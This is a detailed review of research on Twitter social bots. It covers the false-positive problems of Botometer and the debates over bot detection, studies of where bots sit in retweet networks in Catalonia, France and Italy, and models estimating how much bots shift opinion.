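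Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 of Botometer every day for three months on 4,134 accounts known to be people or bots. The people included American and German members of parliament, and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots, so these accounts should have been easy to classify. The researchers then reweighted the data so that 15% of accounts were bots, and applied a strict threshold of 0.76 from an earlier study. Of the accounts above the threshold, 41% were people, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts were German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were people.

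Those results assume that 15% of accounts are bots. They imply that the tool flagged about 2.5% of people and 20% of bots. If only 1% of accounts were bots, roughly 92% of the flagged accounts would be people.

The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots in the main list were above the threshold on some days and below it on others. Botometer's builders replied that some of the German politicians it had flagged as bots might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 of these politicians and found automation in one case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had stopped tweeting.

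### "Not a single social bot"

Tests on known accounts, such as those of politicians and self-declared bots, cannot show how often a detector errs in a real debate, because these accounts are not typical. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) therefore inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged as bots in two real settings.

An earlier study had reported that bots made up 9.9% of the followers of German parties during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in May 2019 with the same threshold and got 51.8%. A fivefold rise in 20 months is much more likely to reflect changes in the bot-detection tool than a real increase in bots. Gallwitz and Kreil then examined every 2,500th account on the list of 270,572 supposed bots by hand, and none of these 109 accounts was a bot. More than a fifth of them had posted only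 one tweet, including a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

Their other sample came from an American study of tweets about vaccines, whose researchers shared the list of 197,971 accounts they had counted as bots. Of the 132 accounts sampled, 11 no longer existed. Gallwitz and Kreil found that 116 of the remaining 121 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. Many were doctors and scientists tweeting under their own names. At least two accounts were in the data because they had shared a post that mentioned vaccinations while seeking a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. The other five accounts used some automation, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs, but not to spread criticism of vaccines.

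Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that social bot research is "fundamentally flawed" and say they have never seen a credible example of a malicious social bot. The samples support a narrower claim, because finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts being bots, which would be some 7,000 among the parties' followers. Their best guess of zero is therefore too confident. Leaving out the 11 deleted accounts also favours their case, since Twitter removed many bots. But even if all 11 had been bots, 88% of the vaccine sample would still have been people without automation.

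They also argue that counting bots with Botometer is circular. Choosing a threshold amounts to assuming a base rate, so researchers who expect many bots will set a low threshold and find many. The 15% base rate built into the tool has the same weakness, because it came from an earlier version of Botometer and was not checked by hand.

This circle is possible to escape if one knows the detector's error rates:

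True share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the example of 100,000 accounts, this gives (5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%), which is the correct 1%. But with a false positive rate of 4%, it would give 2.1%, more than twice as high. When bots are rare, researchers need to know the false positive rate very precisely, and they can only learn it by checking many accounts from the same debate.

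### The replies from builders of detectors

*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the main reply, and its authors include builders of Botometer and one of the researchers behind the Italian study. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Cresci and colleagues call any wholly or partly automated account a social bot, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil also require it to pose as a person and have a malicious operator. By the broader definition, the five automated accounts in the vaccine sample were correctly identified as bots. Cresci and colleagues also object that Gallwitz and Kreil changed their criteria between analyses, sometimes ignoring suspended accounts and sometimes counting them as human.

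These objections are fair, but they do not rescue the vaccine study's count, because the other 116 accounts showed no automation under any definition.

Cresci and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that one tool's failure cannot discredit a whole field. Many methods look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and Gallwitz and Kreil did not test them. Platforms have also removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots, and in some cases they did so independently, which supported the researchers' findings. This is good evidence that malicious bots exist and that researchers can find some of them, but it does not show what share of the accounts flagged in a typical study are bots.

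A detector could catch 99% of bots and still flag mostly people, so a high detection rate also doesn't show what share of flagged accounts are bots. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, cites an independent test in which version 2 of Botometer caught between 92% and 99% of the bots in three collections of social spambots. In the same test, it did worse on types of bots that were not in its training data, a weakness that Ferrara says version 3 addressed.

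Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their chapter that detectors can fail on unfamiliar accounts. They trained detectors on one collection of accounts and tested them on others, and many performed poorly. A few did worse than guessing, which suggests that similar accounts were labelled as bots in one collection and as humans in another. Version 4 of the tool added separate classifiers for different kinds of bots to make it more general. Its builders also advise against treating every account above a threshold as a bot, and prefer comparing the whole distribution of scores between two groups. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reject that comparison too, because their datasets produced different distributions even when the share of bots was identical. Both teams recommend checking a sample of accounts by hand.

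Some of Botometer's builders avoided bot scores when they needed to be sure that accounts were human. For *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020), Yang, Hui and Menczer needed a group of real American voters. Another team had collected the accounts that tweeted #ivoted on election day in 2018 and discarded about 20% because of high bot scores. Yang, Hui and Menczer instead spent about 30 hours looking through the pictures attached to such tweets, and kept 8,092 accounts whose pictures showed that a real person had just voted. This method misses most real voters, because they did not post a picture, but it makes false identifications much less likely.

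### Detection research in 2025 and 2026

Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem". They also see no scientific consensus on how much bots influence people. Detectors need fresh examples of bots, which became harder to collect after Twitter ended free data access. Bots that use language models can also evade current detectors.

Cresci and colleagues also discuss a 2023 paper by Hays and colleagues, who found that very simple classifiers could separate bots from people in some of the standard datasets. This suggests that the datasets are easy because of how researchers collected them. If all the bots in a dataset came from one seller, for example, a detector may only learn to recognise that seller's accounts. Cresci and colleagues reply that such quirks are unavoidable, since one operator's bots resemble one another, and that it is unfair to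 compare a classifier made for one dataset with a general tool. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that high accuracy on these datasets is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

Researchers can look for coordination instead of automation. This suits the study of amplification, because a small group can push a message whether or not software runs its accounts. The Italian squad's links to a single disinformation site would be suspicious even if a few of the 22 "bots" were people. But searching for groups still produces false positives, as Iannucci and colleagues' tests on known operations showed.

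Ariyarathne and colleagues apply their measure of behaviour change to bots as well as to coordinated campaigns. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and the most common values for human accounts were between about 0.1 and 0.3 in every collection they examined. Bots varied much more. Some hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because their operators had given them a new purpose. A classifier with only 20 features based on these values had good accuracy.

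Their bot-detection data contained about 32,000 bots and 43,000 people, and almost half of the people were celebrities. Bots made up 43% of the accounts, far more than in almost any real debate. If the classifier made errors at the same rates in a debate where 1% of accounts were bots, a much larger share of the accounts it flagged as bots would be people.

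## Catalonia and the Yellow Vests: where bots sit in the retweet network

On 1 October 2017, the Catalan government held a referendum on independence from Spain that Spain's constitutional court had ruled illegal. Police used force to stop people voting, and the clashes quickly dominated the debate on Twitter. The network scientist Manlio De Domenico co-wrote two studies of bots in that debate. According to the earlier one, bots inflamed the conflict, but the later one casts doubt on how much they mattered.

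### Bots around prominent supporters of independence

For *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) collected tweets about the Catalan referendum from 22 September to 3 October. They report nearly 4 million posts by almost 1 million users in the abstract, but 3.6 million tweets by 523,000 users in the methods section. A classifier that used ten features of each account's profile labelled nearly one in three users as a bot. These accounts produced 23.6% of all posts and 38.8% of replies.

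The findings about centrality come from a much smaller core network. To leave out fleeting contacts, the researchers kept a link only if one account had retweeted another and had also mentioned or replied to it. This left about 12,000 users, or 2% of the total, with 16,000 links between them. They formed two groups of similar size, which the researchers identified from their hashtags as supporters and opponents of independence. Bots made up 18% of the supporters and 12% of the opponents.

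Stella and colleagues measured centrality with PageRank, which Google devised to rank web pages. Imagine someone who starts at a random account and keeps moving to an account that the current one has retweeted, mentioned or answered, with an occasional jump to a random account. An account's PageRank is the share of time this person spends there. It is high for accounts that get a lot of attention from others, especially from others who are popular themselves. People's average PageRank was 1.8 times that of bots. (The printed averages are about ten times too high for a network of this size, because all the scores must add up to 1. This is probably a misprint and would not affect the ratio.)

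The bots were therefore on the periphery, but they mostly interacted with the same prominent people as everyone else. The number of links an account received from bots had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number it received from people. In randomised networks the correlation disappeared, and the researchers concluded that the bots were targeting influential people strategically. This check is hard to interpret, because if popular accounts kept their many links in the randomised networks, they should still have received links from both bots and people, and some correlation should have remained. As in Italy, bots that shared whatever was popular could also have produced the pattern. The researchers coded 2,413 tweets by hand and found that bots mainly promoted news headlines, which fits this simpler explanation.

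The evidence on inflammatory content is mixed. Messages within the pro-independence group were negative on average and those within the other group were positive, but this was true of people's messages as well as bots'. Negative messages from independence supporters were to be expected given the police violence. The best evidence that bots added inflammatory content of their own is the hashtag #sonunesbesties ("they are beasts") and the terms linked to it, which only accounts labelled as bots posted. The main text makes the same claim about all the negative associations in the pro-independence group, but according to a figure caption, people also contributed to the other hashtags. Although the title uses the word "exposure", the study counted messages directed at people and did not measure how many they saw.

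### Reshuffling the labels

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) returned to the referendum in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, using data on about 630,000 users. They also studied about 880,000 users who had tweeted about the Yellow Vests, a French protest movement for economic justice that began in late 2018.

The researchers divided the accounts into media, unverified bots and humans. Media accounts behaved like bots but had a blue check mark from Twitter showing they were verified. They belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures, and made up less than 1% of users (2,958 in the Catalan data and 4,117 in the French). About four in ten users were unverified bots, and the researchers classed the rest as human.

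To test whether a category of accounts received unusually many retweets, they kept the network fixed and randomly reshuffled the category labels among the accounts. Repeating this many times shows how many retweets each category would receive if the labels were unrelated to retweeting.

The method also works on the small example of a politician, a journalist, Anna, Ben and two bots. The politician and the journalist, taken as the verified accounts, received 16 of the 17 retweets. There are 15 ways to give two "verified" labels to six accounts, and no other pair received as many retweets, so chance would produce this result one time in 15. The two bots gave 12 of the 17 retweets, which is equally unlikely. It is unremarkable that they received none, because Ben also received none and three of the 15 possible pairs therefore have a total of zero. Data from hundreds of thousands of accounts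 can rule out chance much more firmly.

In both countries, bots retweeted others significantly more than expected from the reshuffled data, and people retweeted less. Media accounts received by far the most retweets per account. After adjusting for followers, accounts followed and retweets made, González-Bailón and De Domenico found that bots were only slightly more central than people. They also compared individual messages, adjusting for the author's followers and the tone of the text. Media messages again received the most retweets, followed by bots' messages and then people's.

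### News outlets on Twitter and on the web

González-Bailón and De Domenico also wanted to know whether bots made some news outlets look more important on Twitter than they were elsewhere. They matched 126 French and 73 Spanish outlets to Twitter accounts and compared each outlet's followers and retweets with the estimated share of its country's internet users who visited its site during the protests. Outlets with more visitors tended to have more followers, but did not tend to get more retweets about the protests.

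Outlets that ranked higher on Twitter than on the web had more bots retweeting them, but they also had more people retweeting them. When the researchers divided the number of bots by the total number of retweeters, the relationship disappeared. They concluded that bots did not cause the difference in ranking.

This is good evidence against bots inflating a retweet count by themselves, but not against bots drawing in other people. Suppose 100 accounts retweet an outlet and 40 of them are bots. If 20 more bots join in and nobody else does, the share of bots rises from 40% to 50%, which the test could detect. But if those 20 bots also lead 30 more people to retweet the outlet, 60 of the 150 retweeters are bots. The share is still 40%, so the test can miss the bots' effect.

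### Whether bots are more central than people

Studies of different debates disagree even on whether bots are more or less central than people:

| Study | Debate | Accounts labelled as bots | Who received more attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico | Catalonia, 2017 | nearly a third | People, by a factor of 1.8 |
| González-Bailón and De Domenico | Catalonia, 2017, and France, 2018 | about 40%, without verified accounts | Bots, slightly |
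| Stella, Cristoforetti and De Domenico | Italy, 2018 | 13% | Bots, by a factor of almost 2 |
| Bruno and colleagues | Britain, 2019 (pro-Brexit community) | about 7% across the debate | People, by a factor of 4 |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from which accounts count as bots. *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events* (Stella, Cristoforetti and De Domenico, 2018) found that nine of the ten biggest hubs during the Italian election of March 2018 were "bots". Most were accounts of news media and politicians, which the classifier had labelled as bots from profile data such as tweet and follower counts. González-Bailón and De Domenico put such accounts in a separate category, and did not find the bots' large lead over people in their data.

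The same problem may explain a result from Iran. In the debate about the 2021 presidential election, the most retweeted 1% of accounts in two opposing communities had average bot probabilities of 0.81 and 0.78, according to *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter*. Some of these accounts may have been automated, but others could have been busy media accounts.

False positives make the comparison between bots and people less informative. If 40% of the users in the Catalan debate were bots, there were about 250,000 of them, which is hard to believe. If many of those accounts were really people, the "bot" category would resemble the human one, and any true difference in centrality would look smaller than it was.

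Verified accounts are retweeted so much more than others that errors of this kind are very unlikely to reverse the result. In Britain's pro-Brexit community, Bruno and colleagues found that verified users received an average of 2,924 retweets over the whole period, compared with 23 for other genuine users and about 6 for bots. The highest average for bots was nearly 15 retweets, in a community of Donald Trump's supporters.

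### The first seconds of an article's spread

Average retweets over several weeks may hide the most important feature of bots' activity, its timing. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) studied this timing in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*. From May 2016 to March 2017 they tracked 389,569 articles from 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had listed as unreliable, and collected all 13.6 million public tweets that linked to the articles.

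Shao and colleagues ran Botometer on a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared such articles. It labelled 6% as bots, and these posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to such articles, about seven times as many per account as the others. Among 961 of the most active sharers, it labelled 33% as bots. Botometer may have mislabelled some very active partisans as bots, although Shao and colleagues checked that it did not give accounts high scores just for being active.

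The researchers examined the first hour after each of the 1,000 most widely shared articles appeared on Twitter. Likely bots were most common among the accounts that shared an article in the first few seconds. The researchers conjecture that this early activity exposes many users to an article and makes it more likely to go viral.

That may be true, but we can't test it with these data, because all 1,000 articles went viral. The data include no articles that bots shared just as quickly but that did not go viral. Software that posts every new article from a website will also be among the first to share it, even if nobody is trying to influence how far it spreads. Testing whether early bots help would require comparing similar articles with and without them.

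Bots also tended to mention users with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about millions of illegal votes. The people running such bots may hope that someone famous will share the link.

This tactic may be less effective than it seems. Two of the same researchers worked on a simulation described in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019). In the model, people have short feeds and are most likely to repost the messages that look most appealing, while bots post worthless messages that look at least as appealing as other people's. When popular users were more likely than others to follow the bots, the average quality of messages was at most slightly lower than when the bots' followers were random. Once people followed more than about 1% of the bots, targeting popular users did less damage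 than random targeting. The popular users' feeds filled up with worthless messages, but fewer ordinary users followed the bots directly.

In the real data, people retweeted unreliable articles posted by likely bots almost as often as those posted by other people. Articles that bots shared more also got disproportionately more shares from people. Shao and colleagues interpret this as amplification, but both people and bots may have shared the articles with the most sensational headlines more often.

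### Retweets received and retweets given

PageRank and retweets received both measure how much attention an account's own posts get. A bot that only retweets will score close to zero on retweets received, because it writes nothing for others to retweet and the original author gets the credit for any further retweets it prompts. A low score on these measures therefore does not show that a bot has little influence.

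Most people are also on the periphery of the retweet network. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026), a study of Italian tweets about Covid-19, describes verified users as the main producers of original content and the unverified majority as mostly "spreaders". A peripheral position is therefore normal for any account that amplifies content, human or bot.

High centrality also doesn't prove that many people read an account's messages. The most retweeted message in the study of the 2018 Italian election had 4,313 retweets, but its author had fewer than 100 followers. In the network of strong ties, the author was connected to about 2,700 bots and 55 people. If most of those bots retweeted the message, its human audience may have been very small.

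The number of retweets an account gives is a better measure of its efforts to amplify others, and bots stood out on this measure in both debates that González-Bailón and De Domenico studied. Their findings are therefore compatible with bots amplifying other people, although retweets given measure activity rather than visibility.

Shao and colleagues compared the two measures by deleting accounts from a network of 227,363 users and counting what remained. Deleting the most retweeted accounts, few of which were bots, reduced the spread of unreliable articles most. Deleting the accounts most likely to be bots was the next most effective way to reduce the number of different articles, and it also worked well for the volume of retweets once about 10% of accounts were gone. Deleting the accounts that retweeted most was less effective at removing articles. However, the method almost guarantees that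 amplifiers will seem to matter less than authors, because deleting an author removes every retweet of that author's messages, whereas deleting an amplifier removes only the amplifier's own retweets. Retweets by people who found the message through the amplifier remain, because Twitter's data do not record how they found it.

### How much this helps the squad hypothesis

The distinction between the two measures removes an objection to the idea that small squads of bots have an effect, but it is not evidence that they do. The Italian squad's 22 bots would make up less than 0.01% of the 250,000 accounts labelled as bots in the Catalan data, so the average bot's centrality would be the same whether they were very effective or useless.

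Follower counts allow a rough estimate of reach. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) identified coordinated accounts by how often they retweeted the same messages at about the same time. These accounts were newer than others but had similar numbers of followers on average. If the same is true of political squads, a retweet from a squad member could reach about as many accounts as one from an ordinary user, although some of those followers may be bots.

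If 22 bots each had 500 followers, with no overlap, together they could show a message to 11,000 accounts. This would increase the potential audience of a politician with 200,000 followers by at most 5.5%, but it could increase that of a local candidate with 2,000 followers more than sixfold. A squad should therefore help obscure accounts far more than famous ones, yet the Italian squad mainly retweeted accounts that were already prominent.

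In June 2019 Twitter disclosed that it had suspended 130 fake accounts, which it described as "directly associated" with the Catalan independence movement, specifically the party Esquerra Republicana de Catalunya. They behaved much like a squad. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), 75 of them were active and posted 2,344 tweets, of which 1,453 were retweets. The three accounts they retweeted most were verified accounts associated with the party.

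But the group was not very active, averaging about 19 retweets per active account over the whole dataset, which extends into 2019. Even if all of these retweets had fallen within the twelve days that Stella and colleagues studied, they would have made up only 0.04% of the tweets collected. According to DFRLab's *Catalonia Twitter Takedown*, which gives the year as 2017 in one place and 2018 in another, 57 of the accounts were created on a single day in December. Both dates are after the referendum. The accounts also made little use of automation apps, so a search for bots might have missed many of them.

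DFRLab reports about 7,500 retweets for #FemXarxa, the group's most retweeted hashtag, far more than the fake accounts made themselves. The hashtag probably would have had many retweets without them, because it belonged to a public campaign that asked independence supporters to follow one another and share its messages. The fake accounts may also have attracted real support.

Fake accounts appeared on both sides. Twitter also released data on 259 accounts that it linked to the conservative Partido Popular. Some of these accounts' messages accused Spain's prime minister of being too conciliatory towards the separatists. ASPI notes that the party denied any involvement.

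### Effects that retweet counts could miss

Bots could also affect a debate without amplifying anything. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, studied the Black Lives Matter protests that followed George Floyd's killing in 2020. They looked at whether the accounts around each of 3,291 people were connected to one another by retweets. The more those accounts had interacted with bots at the protests' peak on 7 and 8 June, the more of these connections had disappeared by early September. The same was true of whole communities, and the loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement.

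If bots caused this, they could harm a movement even while retweeting its messages. But the study is correlational, and bots may gather where people retweet one another for a few days during a crisis and then lose interest. The classifier also labelled 55% of the core accounts as bots. If many of these were people, some of the measured contact with bots was really contact between people.

González-Bailón and De Domenico acknowledge that they did not measure opinions, although other researchers have modelled how bots might have shifted them in the Yellow Vests debate. They also did not examine whether bots hijacked hashtags or manipulated the ranking of content, and they write that bots "may turn out to be more successful" at these tactics. A small group of bots that got a hashtag onto the trending list might lead thousands of people to tweet about it, but in the retweet network those bots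 could still look like busy accounts that nobody retweeted.

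## The 2016 US debate, Brexit and the Yellow Vests: estimating how far bots move opinion

Retweet counts do not show whether anybody changed their mind, so some researchers have modelled how Twitter users influence one another and calculated what opinions would be with and without bots. Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, did this for arguments about the second debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016, about Brexit and about the Yellow Vests. In their model, 396 bots in the American data shifted average opinion considerably, while almost 6,000 bots in the Brexit data had hardly any effect. These shifts were calculated rather than observed, so they depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

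### How the model works

Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, where 1 means full support for Trump, Brexit or the Yellow Vests. Whenever an account posts, its followers move a little towards the opinion in the post:

New opinion = (1 − w) × old opinion + w × opinion in the post

Here w measures how easily the post sways the follower, and it shrinks over time as people become set in their views. Some accounts have w = 0 from the start, so their opinions never change. The researchers call these accounts stubborn and treat all bots this way.

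An account that posts more often pulls its followers more often. Eventually the pulls on a user from different sides cancel out, and the user's opinion settles at an average of the opinions they read, weighted by how much each source posts:

Final opinion = Σ (source's posts × source's opinion) / Σ (source's posts)

Suppose Anna follows a friend with an opinion of 0.4 who posts 10 times, and a bot with an opinion of 0 that posts 30 times. Her opinion ends up at (10 × 0.4 + 30 × 0) / 40 = 0.1, whereas without the bot it would end up at 0.4. If Ben follows only Anna, his opinion also ends up at 0.1, although he never sees the bot's posts.

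In a real network this gives one equation for each user who can be persuaded. The researchers solved the equations together, once with the bots and once without them. They estimated the bots' influence as the difference in the persuadable users' average opinion between the two solutions.

Anna's starting opinion does not appear in the formula, so she would still have ended up at 0.1 if she had started at 0.85. Final opinions across the whole network also depend only on the stubborn accounts, whose views everyone else just passes on. This assumption gives a small number of bots a large influence on opinion.

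### Measuring opinions and finding bots

To estimate users' opinions, the researchers trained a neural network to score tweets. They found users with partisan phrases in their profiles, such as "votetrump" or "ImWithHer", and labelled all of these users' tweets on the topic as fully for or fully against. The network matched these labels on 83% to 92% of the tweets set aside for testing. It gave less extreme scores to some obvious cases, such as 0.33 for a tweet telling Trump that his campaign was untenable. The researchers used the average score of a user's tweets as that user's opinion, and counted users as stubborn if their average was 0.1 or lower, or 0.9 or higher.

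The bot detector used only the retweet network, relying on the idea that bots retweet people but people rarely retweet bots. Each retweet carries a penalty that depends on the labels of the two accounts: 0.44 if a bot retweets a person, 0.61 if a person retweets a person, 0.83 if a bot retweets a bot and 1 if a person retweets a bot. The detector looks for the labels with the lowest total penalty, giving more weight to retweets that involve very active retweeters and popular authors. Leaving the weights aside, an account that retweets two people and that nobody retweets has a total penalty of 0.88 as a bot and 1.22 as a person, so the detector labels it a bot.

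Many enthusiastic supporters of a politician also retweet a lot and are rarely retweeted. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues tested the detector on about 300 hand-labelled accounts for each of six events, and it mostly did better than Botometer. But they had told the labellers to consider how much each account retweeted, so the test was partly circular. The six events included the American debate but not Brexit or the Yellow Vests, so we don't know how accurate the detector was for those two. It labelled 12% of users in the Yellow Vests data as bots, while González-Bailón and De Domenico, using a different detector and different data, put the figure at about 40%.

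### Results for the three debates

| | US debate | Brexit | Yellow Vests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Jan–Nov 2016 | Sept 2018–Jan 2019 | Jan–Apr 2019 |
| Users | 77,563 | 104,755 | 40,456 |
| Accounts labelled as bots | 396 (0.5%) | 5,854 (5.6%) | 4,874 (12%) |
| Bots in favour / against | 260 / 136 | 1,923 / 3,931 | 3,383 / 1,491 |
| Modelled average without bots | 0.58 | almost the same as with bots | 0.17 |
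| Modelled average with bots | 0.43 | about 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Average measured from tweets | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between modelled and measured opinions | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The bots in the American data moved average opinion against Trump, even though almost two thirds of them supported him. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues attribute this to posting rates. The median anti-Trump bot posted 475 tweets, compared with 318 for the median pro-Trump bot. Follower counts do not seem to explain it, because the two groups had similar numbers of followers among the users studied (medians of 54 and 46).

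However, the difference between the medians is too small to make up for the difference in the number of bots. If every bot had posted its side's median number of tweets, the pro-Trump bots would still have posted more in total, about 83,000 tweets to 65,000. The anti-Trump shift must therefore come from the most active anti-Trump bots or from who followed them. The busiest 5% of anti-Trump bots, only about seven accounts, posted at least 2,331 tweets each.

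When the researchers ran the model with the same posting rate for every account, the bots moved the average slightly towards Trump, from 0.23 to 0.25, which supports the explanation based on posting rates. But equalizing the rates also lowered the average without bots from 0.58 to 0.23, more than twice the shift they attribute to the bots. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumption that thirty posts are thirty times as persuasive as one. In reality, people may start to ignore an account that posts constantly, and a ranked feed may show them only a few of its posts.

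Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues were surprised that the bots in the Brexit data had so little effect, since they posted much more than other users. They point to the structure of the network, and note that these bots had no more followers than other users. A simpler explanation may be that the bots' mix of views resembled everyone else's. About 33% of the bots favoured Brexit, and the average opinion measured from users' tweets was 0.34. Such bots would not move the average much, however often they posted. They could still have pushed some users strongly towards Brexit and others strongly away from it, with the opposite shifts cancelling out in the average.

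In the Yellow Vests data, supporters of the movement had more bots than opponents did, and their bots were more active, with a median of 37 tweets compared with 18. But much of the large shift probably comes from treating bots as stubborn. Without the bots, only 1,801 users counted as stubborn, and the great majority of them opposed the movement. The 4,874 bots made up about 73% of the accounts that determine the result, compared with about 5% in the American data, so removing them was bound to change the average a lot. If many of them were actually people who could change their minds, the estimate is wrong even if the rest of the model is right.

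### How reliable the estimates are

The result also depends on who counts as stubborn. In the American data, the shift was 0.19 when only users within 0.075 of either extreme counted as stubborn, 0.15 with the main cut-off of 0.1, and 0.05 with a cut-off of 0.15. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues reasonably argue that the widest definition includes people who are not really stubborn, but they admit that their main cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

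The average with bots stayed at 0.42 or 0.43, while the average without bots varied between 0.48 and 0.61. The model is thus least stable for the hypothetical network without bots, which nobody can check. The same is true of the Yellow Vests data, where widening the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the average without bots from 0.17 to 0.28. The shift fell from 0.24 to 0.10, although the paper's table gives the latter as 0.16.

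The model's correlations with users' measured opinions seem to be better evidence for it, but mainly in the Brexit and Yellow Vests data, where they were high (0.78). In the American data the correlation was 0.43, so the model accounted for only about 18% of the variation between users (0.43 squared) in the debate where very few bots supposedly had a large effect.

Even a high correlation would not show that accounts changed their followers' opinions. People tend to follow accounts they already agree with, so the average opinion of the accounts someone follows would predict that person's opinion even if nobody changed their mind. The model also describes where opinions would end up after a long time, and an election may come well before then. A better test is to survey the same people repeatedly and compare those exposed to an operation with those who were not, as other researchers did for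 Russian accounts in the 2016 campaign.

### Bots that make people fall silent

Bots could also change what people say without changing what they think. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who believe they are in the minority are less willing to speak. Their silence makes their side look even smaller, which silences more of them.

A simplified example shows why a few bots might be enough. Suppose people speak only if at least half the voices around them agree with them. Anna hears five people who agree with her and five who disagree, so she speaks. If one bot joins the other side, only 5 of 11 voices agree with her and she falls silent. Her friends who share her view now hear one fewer supporter, and some of them may fall silent too. If eight of the ten had agreed with her, one bot would have made no difference.

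Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this process in networks of people with opposing views. The most central person's opinion became the consensus 60% to 70% of the time. In a highly polarised network, bots that made up 2% to 4% of participants could tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position and how densely connected the network was.

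If the two sides start out equal, each should win about half the time without bots. Winning two times out of three would then be a real advantage, but far from control of the debate. In a debate with 100,000 participants on a large platform, 2% to 4% would mean 2,000 to 4,000 bots. A small squad could reach that share only in a much smaller discussion, such as one among 1,000 people in a single town.

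### Whether more active bots have more influence

In the model that Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues used, a bot that posts more always pulls its followers closer to its own opinion. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, assumed that people listen less to those who differ from them, and so reached a very different conclusion.

In a simulated network, each person holds a set of beliefs. When one person sends another a message about a belief on which they differ, the chance that the recipient adopts it equals the share of beliefs they have in common. A bot with fixed beliefs also sends messages to some of the people. If Anna and Ben share three of five beliefs, Ben has a 60% chance of adopting what Anna tells him. If a very active bot first changes two of Anna's beliefs that Ben shares, that chance falls to 20%, which makes it harder for her to pass the bot's beliefs on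 to him.

In the simulations, bots with fewer connections and lower activity could spread their beliefs further, because a less active bot changes people slowly enough for them to keep influencing their friends. Very active bots even won over fewer of their direct contacts, perhaps because these people dropped the new beliefs when none of their friends shared them.

This result comes from a simple network with a single bot, and it depends on the assumption that people stop listening to friends whose views become too different from their own. For political beliefs, that seems at least as plausible as the assumption that people average everything they read. Posting more helps a bot in one model but not in the other, so neither is a safe basis for estimating how much a few very active bots influenced a real debate.

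### Followers, flooding and targets

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, simulated what people see, without modelling their opinions. They used the follower network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts from 2017, all of which had shared at least one link to an unreliable news source, and added about 500 fake accounts. Each account's feed holds the 15 most recent messages from the accounts it follows. At every step, an account either posts something new or reposts a message from its feed. The chance that an account reposts a message is proportional to the product of the message's appeal, the number of times the accounts it follows have shared the message, and a factor that falls as the message ages.

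The fake accounts posted only worthless messages, and the researchers measured how far the average quality of messages in real users' feeds fell. They varied how many real users followed the fake accounts (infiltration), how many times the fake accounts shared each message (flooding), and how often their messages had the highest possible appeal (deception).

| Tactic | Chance that a real user follows a given fake account | Quality compared with a network without fake accounts |
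|---|---|---|
| Infiltration alone | 10% | less than half |
| Flooding, 64 times the normal exposure | 1% | less than 70% |
| Every fake message has maximum appeal | 1% | about 70% |
| All three together | 10% | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration does the most damage. Their comparison somewhat favors infiltration because it assumes that each real user has a 10% chance of following each fake account. At that rate, each fake account has about 1,000 followers, compared with about 180 for the average real account in the network, and each real user follows about 50 fake accounts. Few operations are likely to achieve this. On the other hand, the figures for flooding and appeal include whatever damage the 1% infiltration did by itself.

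In this model, adding fake accounts has the same effect as giving each one more followers. Twenty-two bots with 1,000 followers each would have roughly the same effect as 500 bots with 44 followers each. A small group of bots could do as much as a large botnet, but only if many real people followed each bot in the group.

Fake accounts did less damage when they targeted popular users, partisans or people who often shared misinformation than when their followers were random. Three of the same researchers had already found this for popular users in their 2019 simulation. But the researchers measured damage to the whole network. Targeting leaves most other users alone, which may not matter to someone who wants to influence one party's supporters.

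The simulation also recorded views, which Twitter's data did not include. Roughly ten times as many accounts saw a message as reposted it, but views grew more slowly than reposts. With ten times as many reposts, messages from fake accounts got about 6 times as many views, and messages from real accounts got less than 4 times as many. So even in a simulation without hidden ranking rules, a bot that doubles a message's reposts does not double its audience.

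Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out personalised ranking and recommendations from strangers. Both matter more on today's platforms than they did on Twitter in 2017.

### Retweet cascades without the coordinated accounts

To estimate how far a real message would have spread without the coordinated accounts that shared it, researchers need to know whose tweet or retweet each person saw. Twitter's data do not record this, so researchers have to guess, for instance by assuming that people who retweeted the message saw it from the most recent retweeter they follow.

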